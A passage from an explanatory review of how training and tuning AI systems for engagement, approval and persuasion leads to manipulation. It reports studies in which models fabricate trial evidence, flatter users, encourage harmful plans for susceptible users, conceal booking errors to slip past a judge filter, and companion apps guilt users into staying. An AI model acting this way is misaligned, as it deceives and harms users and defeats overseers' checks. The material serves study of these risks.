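They then simulated how far generated posts and real tweets would spread through the whole network from the same starting points. A generated Leave post reached 2,799 users and a real one 2,700. For Remain, the generated post reached 2,422 users and the real one 3,739. The generated post therefore reached 35% fewer users, which hardly fits the researchers' description of the results as highly comparable. It also began by calling Brexit "the most gravity issue facing the UK", so real users might not have shared it.

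The simulated spread of the most popular Brexit tweets correlated with their actual retweets, although the simulation predicted far too much engagement. The researchers fitted the relationship using a method that excludes outliers, which makes the fit look better than it would with all the tweets.

By design, these simulated users ignored anything they disagreed with, so the model could not gain from provoking them. People on X often reply to posts that annoy them. The experiment shows that a model can learn an audience's opinions from engagement alone and repeat them back. This is content drift, but it is manipulation only if the posts also mislead readers, and neither the reward nor the analysis accounted for whether the posts were true.

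### A reward for changing beliefs

The strongest independent evidence that this kind of training can produce deception comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror that the accused was guilty. It was rewarded for changing the juror's mind. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the model must have invented any evidence that was not on it.

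After each turn, the juror gave a probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for following the required format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. With a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger.

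Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". They also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, one where a seller persuaded a buyer to view a house and another where a nutritionist advised a patient.

Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times, so even a weak audience preference can have a much larger effect than El and Zou found. Under the selection formula, a false draft with a 60% chance of beating a true one raises the share of false drafts from 1.66% to only 1.99% in one round. If the model learns from the winners and then competes again, the share reaches about 9.6% after ten rounds.

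Wei and colleagues also checked whether dishonest tactics worked. They analysed 8,800 persuasion attempts, adjusting for the case, the model and the instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief, but so was logical argument. An honest prosecutor could do well too, but the reward did not favour honesty.

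Some of the fabrications may not have been deliberate. When the researchers later asked the models whether invented claims were true, models at later stages of training accepted the same claims more often, especially while playing the prosecutor. Training had made the models more likely to produce fabrications and worse at recognising them.

### Attempts to keep the training honest

Wei and colleagues compared several remedies. Explaining in the prompt which tactics were acceptable helped a little at first, and fine-tuning on honest examples beforehand helped more. Both effects faded as the models trained for persuasion. Some models correctly noted in their reasoning which tactics were forbidden and then used them. Models in El and Zou's study likewise broke an instruction to stay faithful to the facts.

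Teaching the models to recognise fabrications did not solve the problem either. They became almost perfect at detecting invented evidence but used dishonest tactics about as often as before.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of dishonest tactic a model used, so a kind that raised the juror's belief by less than 0.3 lowered the model's reward overall. Combined with guidance in the prompt, this penalty cut the average number of dishonest tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Adding honest examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. Training still made the penalised models more persuasive, but much less so than the models trained without a penalty.

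The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts, perhaps partly because it applied once for each kind of tactic, however often the model used it. A model that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalising each false claim might work better.

The same language model played the juror, detected the dishonest tactics for the penalty and measured the results, so the trained models may have learned partly to avoid what that model notices. Checking their arguments with a different model, or with people, would show how much of the improvement is real.

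## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot's user judges answers about their own plans, health or marriage, whereas the simulated juror in Wei and colleagues' experiment judged arguments about somebody else. Users often judge by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and companies can train models on those clicks. The obvious risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

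### How approval enters training

OpenAI explains how it updates the models behind ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first trains a model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's resulting behaviour depends on how these signals are weighted, as a feed's ranking does.

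A thumbs-up rates a single answer. Developers can also show a user or a paid annotator two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Data on how often people come back can influence a chatbot even if it isn't part of the reward. Before release, OpenAI tries a new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they use the service. If a company releases whichever version does best in such tests, it selects for whatever brings people back, just as it would when using short experiments to choose between recommenders.

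Approval differs from engagement on social media. Someone who writes a furious reply to a post on X has engaged with it but would be unlikely to give it a thumbs-up, so training on approval should favour agreement over provocation. A rating is also more deliberate than a click and may be a better guide to what people value. But users often rate an answer before acting on it, and they can't see everything the chatbot did.

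A model trained on users' approval also has more information about the person judging it than one trained on paid annotators' ratings. Its input includes the user's worries and may include notes from earlier conversations, so it can learn to treat different people differently. Paid annotators are normally anonymous, so a model trained on their ratings can learn only what pleases them on average, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

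### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and built four settings with about 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
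| Booking help | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risk | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely. This method does not need paired answers to compare. The updated model then talked to new users, and the cycle repeated.

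Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she may take medication from work, sell it and replace it after a win. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

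The researchers wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would, and they made some of it easy to learn. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky advice had a good time and gave higher ratings. At first, every simulated user also rewarded harmful answers, which is least realistic in the therapy setting, where many real people would value a difficult truth.

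### Singling out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues divided the therapy chatbot's users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving well with everyone else.

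An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose independent users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 3, while gameable users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. With 2% of users gameable, the average ratings are

**sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92**

**encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12**

**encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02**

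Targeting gets the most approval, but it raises the average by only 0.1. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement in satisfaction, even though every gameable user was now getting harmful answers.

In further tests, apparently with equal numbers of gameable and independent users, the researchers removed the word "gullible" and made a favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles. The model still learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made the model more careful at first.

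When both groups had identical opening messages, the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with independent ones. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating whenever the model's estimated probability that a user is gameable exceeds 50%, so some independent users will receive it by mistake.

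These ratings did not come from real users, whose ratings are noisier. But the result at 2% means that sensible feedback from most people is not enough protection. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors (2024) in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### Why the safeguards fell short

The first remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy setting this had little effect, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. One likely reason is that the examples included few users who resembled the gameable ones, so the model could learn to behave well in general and still behave badly with gameable users.

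The same safety examples did improve the models' scores on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the examples had worked. The tests also missed much of the harm in models trained without the extra safety examples. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Such tests consist of quiz questions or requests for comments on a poem, with no sign that the user is susceptible.

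The second remedy was to use another model, GPT-4o mini, to filter the conversations. The researchers removed those it classified as harmful before training. They tried several versions, including one with a list of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned from borderline cases that had passed and went on to produce plainly harmful answers. In the other two settings, the judge often missed the problem. When helping with bookings, the model could be stopped from falsely claiming success, so it instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Travellers will eventually discover a false confirmation,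 but they may never realise that a question about the weather was hiding an error. The judge's instructions stated explicitly that concealing errors counted as deception.

Asking a model to reason before answering did not help either. The trained models almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's well-being, although their training had included no written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, a caring explanation does not show that the advice is safe.

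### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

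The checks before release gave mixed results. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

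OpenAI had to weigh a few people's negative impressions of the update against favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

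OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

In its fuller account of 2 May, the company announced changes to how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, and problems such as deception or unreliability could block a launch even if user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and release some models to volunteers first. These commitments are sensible, but neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic the withdrawn model was or a limit that later models must meet.

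### What OpenAI established about the cause

According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if user ratings make up half of the reward, the flattering answer leads by 0.70 to 0.65. It leads whenever ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

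It is certain that OpenAI added the ratings signal, that the new model was more sycophantic and that the usual checks did not stop it. The company presents the rest as an "early assessment". It says that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI could isolate the effect of the ratings by training the same model with and without them and keeping everything else fixed. Neither account reports such a comparison. The user trial doesn't isolate the effect either, because people may have liked the update for other reasons.

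An outside commentary, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, argues that thumbs ratings and user trials will push sycophancy to an absurd level wherever companies rely on them. The experiments by Williams and colleagues make this plausible. However, OpenAI describes such ratings as a normal part of its training, and the version it restored was more balanced. The outcome probably depends on how much weight the ratings carry and what counteracts them.

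### How sycophantic answers affect judgement

GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

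The models also endorsed statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. Most answers took no clear position.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in a Reddit conflict and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic answers, compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

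| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received a sycophantic answer felt more justified and less inclined to repair the relationship, and they preferred the sycophantic adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. This may be because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often.

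The third experiment used a critical chatbot as the comparison. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, this chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to an unfair critic. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval.

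It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, so participants who became more confident were not necessarily mistaken. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that participants' judgement got worse, because Reddit users had already found the poster at fault. All three experiments measured intentions shortly after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

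Evidence on other kinds of question is mixed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including the ordinary one. Two hundred people each discussed policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They changed their stated opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. The paper also cites one earlier experiment that found that sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and another that found that sycophantic help kept users from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

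The most serious reports concern people who develop delusions while talking to a chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbot messages in the conversations it analysed ascribed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The logs can't show whether the flattery caused the delusions, since a person who already has grand ideas also invites such replies.

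### Whether users prefer flattery

In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to the adviser who took their side.

Naveed and Fain included the missing comparison with an ordinary chatbot. They compared the default model with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, be mildly sycophantic or be strongly sycophantic. They first tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. They then asked the participants in the policy discussions to rate the version they had used on a scale from 1 to 5.

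| | Accuracy first | Default | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Respect | 3.66 | – | 4.47 |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 | – |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 | – |

Participants liked the accuracy-first version least, but they liked neither sycophantic version significantly more than the default. The default already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. This suggests that companies' commercial incentive is mainly to leave an agreeable model as it is, because making it more flattering might gain them little and making it blunter could reduce users' approval.

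Participants exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, whether or not it flattered them, though the study limited each discussion to seven turns. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Flattery may matter less when a task is easy and the user can judge the result.

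These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and participants never saw the accuracy test. The accuracy-first version also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement.

### Warmth without agreement

That possibility supports the best defence of an agreeable chatbot, that people want some warmth and it does them no harm. Some participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed users' posts about ChatGPT, found that some users valued its validation as accessible emotional support. Other users wrote that constant validation had made people feel justified in cutting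 themselves off from friends who were trying to help.

People seem to distinguish between kinds of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who found a chatbot more obsequious rated the quality of its information lower (a correlation of about −0.3), while those who found it more excited rated the information higher (0.26). These correlations don't establish cause, since people who like a chatbot may describe its manner more kindly.

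In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues rewrote both the supportive and the critical answers in the tone of a close friend to test the effect of warmth. The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but the verdict had a large effect. A chatbot can apparently tell someone kindly that they were wrong without doing more harm than if it said so coldly.

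So the defence holds for tone but not for unearned agreement. A thumbs-up doesn't record which of the two the user liked, and a model trained on it may learn both. Developers could ask raters to choose between answers that give the same verdict in different tones, and use other evidence to decide which verdicts to reward.

Whether unearned agreement is manipulation depends partly on whether users recognise it. Many would enjoy obvious flattery but discount it. Participants in these experiments, however, called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest" about as often as the critical one, and it had more influence on those who thought it objective. Telling participants that the answer came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it without reducing its influence. The experiments did not test whether the chatbot would still influence people who knew it had been instructed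 to take their side.

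## Companion chatbots and machine-made feeds

People use companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai for the conversation itself, with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Most people who open ChatGPT, by contrast, want help with something and can leave once they have it. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so the company usually gains if users stay longer. Meta and OpenAI have taken a similar approach to video, with feeds in which a model generates every clip.

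### Replies to users who say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They sent 200 farewells to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o first played the user for four exchanges of casual chat, and the researchers then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies. The abstract calls the messages "1,200 real farewells", but no real users took part in this stage.

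In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one tactic that the researchers considered emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. The researchers sorted the tactics into six categories:

- **Premature exit:** suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.
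- **Emotional neglect:** claiming that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes.
- **Pressure to respond:** demanding an answer to a question.
- **Fear of missing out:** hinting at something the user will miss, such as a selfie.
- **Restraint:** role-playing physical force, such as grabbing the user's arm.
- **Ignoring the farewell:** carrying on as if the user had not mentioned leaving.

Premature exit was the most common category and also the most doubtful, since people often ask a friend "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Excluding replies with that label would reduce the overall rate to 24.6%.

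These rates apply only to conversations in which the user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues examined usage records from three chatbots, including Flourish, and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations and in more than half of the longest ones. If users of the five apps behave similarly, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell.

### Longer conversations and their cost

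The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In an online experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, then chose one of three farewells. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative message, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

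| Reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48* |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43* |
| Restraint | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

*The difference from the neutral goodbye could be due to chance. Some replies used more than one tactic. The experiments did not test replies that ignored the farewell, which made up 3% of the manipulative replies.

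All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The abstract's figure of "up to 14×" more engagement is the increase in messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is so large because people hardly ever wrote back after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the fear-of-missing-out reply added 82 seconds and about three messages.

Some of this engagement came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, 50 for each tactic. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, apparently to avoid offending the chatbot. A third of those who received the restraint message reacted with discomfort or annoyance. A company that counted messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

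Anger helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked through curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it made participants more curious but did not increase how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the conversation, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The reply resembles the moreish content in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which keeps people from leaving without giving them more of what they value.

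The reply also appeared to do the company no harm. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit or to warn others about the app. Repeated exposure might change this, but they read the reply only once. Participants in the chat experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than someone with a real reason to go.

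### Why one app had none

De Freitas and colleagues say the result for Flourish supports their view that an app's replies depend on what its makers want from it. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no paid extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without using these tactics.

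The study does not show which difference between the apps mattered. Chai carried advertising and sold extras, yet it had the lowest rate among the other five apps. PolyBuzz and Talkie also carried advertising and had the highest rates. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may refuse to let go regardless of what the company has optimised. Engagement could still contribute indirectly if clingy characters get used more and an app gives its most-used characters more prominence.

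The mix of tactics also fits poorly with a system tuned to keep people talking. Such a system should have favoured the fear-of-missing-out reply, which held people longest and did not put them off, but the apps used it in only 16% of their manipulative replies. They used emotional neglect more often, although it gained the least time and made people much more inclined to quit. This is not conclusive, because long-standing users may be more susceptible to guilt than strangers in an experiment. But it makes careful optimisation a less likely explanation than the apps' business models alone would suggest. Chatbots may instead be imitating needy characters from fiction. The researchers leave open whether the tactics come from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

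### Feeds of generated video

In a feed such as Meta's Vibes, a user types a description or picks an existing clip to remix, and a model generates a short video. Meta's *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (2025) presents the feed as a place to create, remix and share these clips. According to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI video feed "Vibes" in Europe*, Meta gradually adapts the suggestions to what each user likes. Vibes therefore works like other recommender systems, but with generated clips.

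Remixing could make such a pool drift even if nobody trains the video model on users' reactions. Suppose 5% of clips are provocative and each attracts twice as many remixes as an ordinary clip. If every remix keeps the tone of the original, provocative clips will make up 9.5% of the first generation of remixes and about 30% of the third. Authors on Facebook needed months to learn what the ranking rewarded, whereas someone can remix a popular clip in minutes. Training the video model on reactions would be a further step, like training language models on simulated audiences.

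Vibes launched in the United States in September 2025. By February 2026 Meta was testing a separate app for it in Brazil and Mexico (Social Media Today, 2026, *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*). Meta cited "strong early traction", but Kumari (2026) notes in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* that it gave no usage numbers. In July Meta extended the idea to games with Pocket, an app in which users describe a small game, AI writes the code, and other people find the result in a social feed (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*).

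OpenAI's version, the Sora app, did not last. The company launched it on 30 September 2025 to capture some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Users could scan their faces and put themselves, or anyone who had agreed to it, into generated scenes. Some evaded the restrictions and made fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, and both men's daughters asked them to stop.

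Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to Appfigures data cited in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Downloads measure new users, not time spent, but the fall suggests that an endless supply of generated video does not guarantee an audience. The app earned an estimated $2.1 million over its lifetime from users who bought credits to make more videos.

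OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on the company's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the decision to the computing power that Sora consumed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, once scrolling for three hours on a Saturday. OpenAI may revive Sora, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*.

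### Generated questions and rage bait

Generated text can also prompt people to write. The question-and-answer site Quora has an account called the Quora Prompt Generator that posts questions automatically. In *How AI ruined Quora*, jonn describes being repeatedly emailed foolish questions. He discovered that many came from this account only after he saw another user complain about it. Readers had to click through several pages to learn who had asked a question. Foolish questions may draw more answers than sensible ones because people enjoy correcting them, but jonn does not show that Quora chose the questions for that reason.

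An operator can also instruct a model to seek engagement without training it to do so. In the experiment in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), one GPT-4o chat tool had standing instructions to encourage users to like and comment on content, but also to improve their understanding and their trust in reliable information. An operator can therefore ask a model to seek engagement without permitting it to mislead.

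The clearest examples of manipulative generated content are individual videos. During delays to SNAP, the American food benefit, people posted AI-generated clips of supposed claimants, many showing Black women with crying children. In one, a woman says taxpayers are responsible for her seven children by seven men. The Independent calls this AI rage bait and reports that Fox News changed the headline of an article about such videos to say they were AI-generated, then took the article down. Viewers who took the clips for real testimony were angry about something that had not happened, so the clips are manipulative under any of the definitions used here.

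It is much harder to say how common such material is. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025), published in *New Media & Society*, links the use of generative tools for engagement to online abuse. It draws on case studies in digital ethnography, the close observation of what people do online. These can show how people make and spread such content, but not what share of posts it accounts for.

Even with a large sample, researchers would have to decide what to count. Oxford University Press, which made "rage bait" its word of the year for 2025, defines it as content "deliberately designed" to provoke anger, according to University of Virginia's *What makes ‘rage bait’ so hard to ignore?* (2025). Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) also include intent in their definition in *From Detection to Characterization*. They trained language models to detect rage bait in Japanese posts on X, whether written by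 people or machines. A classifier given only a post can detect provocative wording but can only infer its purpose, so such counts may include sincere anger.

### Manipulation, optimisation and cause

Reports about these products often conflate three claims: that a product contains manipulative material, that someone optimised the product for engagement, and that the optimisation produced the material. The evidence for each claim differs from product to product.

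| | Manipulative material | Optimisation for engagement | Optimisation as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | Documented in five of six | Likely from how they earn money, but the farewell study did not examine it | Open |
| Vibes | Not measured | Documented for the choice of clips | Open |
| Sora | Documented for some users' fake videos | Attention was a commercial aim | Doubtful, since users chose what to make |
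| Quora's questions | Foolish questions, but no clear manipulation | Open | Open |
| Videos about food benefits | Documented | Likely aim of the people who posted them | Open |

None of these cases establishes the third claim. Experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues show that rewarding a model for approval or persuasion can produce manipulation, which makes the claim plausible for companion apps. To test it, a company could compare its model's replies to farewells before and after training on engagement, with the same characters and instructions. Records of its user trials would also help, especially if it had tried several kinds of reply and chosen the one that kept users talking longest.

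### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have acted while the question remains open. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect in July 2026, and New York and California had acted earlier.

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. Providers must tell users at the start that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours during long conversations, and follow a crisis protocol if someone mentions suicide or self-harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*.

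California's first such law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 with similar duties and some extra protection for users known to be minors. The law covers chatbots that can meet social or emotional needs and excludes most customer service tools, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). From 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals and suicide protocols.

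Reminders that a chatbot is an AI are unlikely to do much about manipulative farewells. The tactics appeared after four exchanges, long before a three-hour notice would, and the participants who answered politely already knew they were talking to an AI.

California's newer law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), could do more for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as part of a set of bills that also restricts teenagers' use of "addictive" social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

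National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the default settings for children, which only a parent or guardian can change. These settings limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications and disable the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must also assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and document how they will reduce those risks.

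The time limits apply whether or not anyone can prove that an app was built to hold attention. They cap the extra time an app can gain from a manipulative farewell, but they also cut short conversations that a lonely teenager finds helpful. Disabling memory removes some of the information a model could use to single out susceptible users, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did. Neither protection applies once an operator has established that a user is an adult.

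At the start of 2026, American regulators were mostly asking questions and issuing warnings. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general warned that "sycophantic and delusional" answers may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. It also describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. The agency could use that power to obtain the training records and trial results that would show whether companies had selected these farewells for engagement.

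## Testing language models for manipulation

Tests for manipulation can measure a chatbot's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, which is how far its output changes what people believe or do. Propensity is much easier to measure because another language model can read the outputs and count the tactics, while measuring efficacy requires human participants.

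Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study comes from Google DeepMind and tests the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### How the Google DeepMind study worked

Each participant made a choice in one of three domains. In public policy, they decided whether to support a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a sum of money between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In health, they chose between two fictional supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

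Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then marked it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn in one of three ways:

- **Cards (the control):** They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side, and used no chatbot.
- **Hidden goal:** They chatted with Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side but not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
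- **Told to manipulate:** They chatted with Gemini, which had a secret goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

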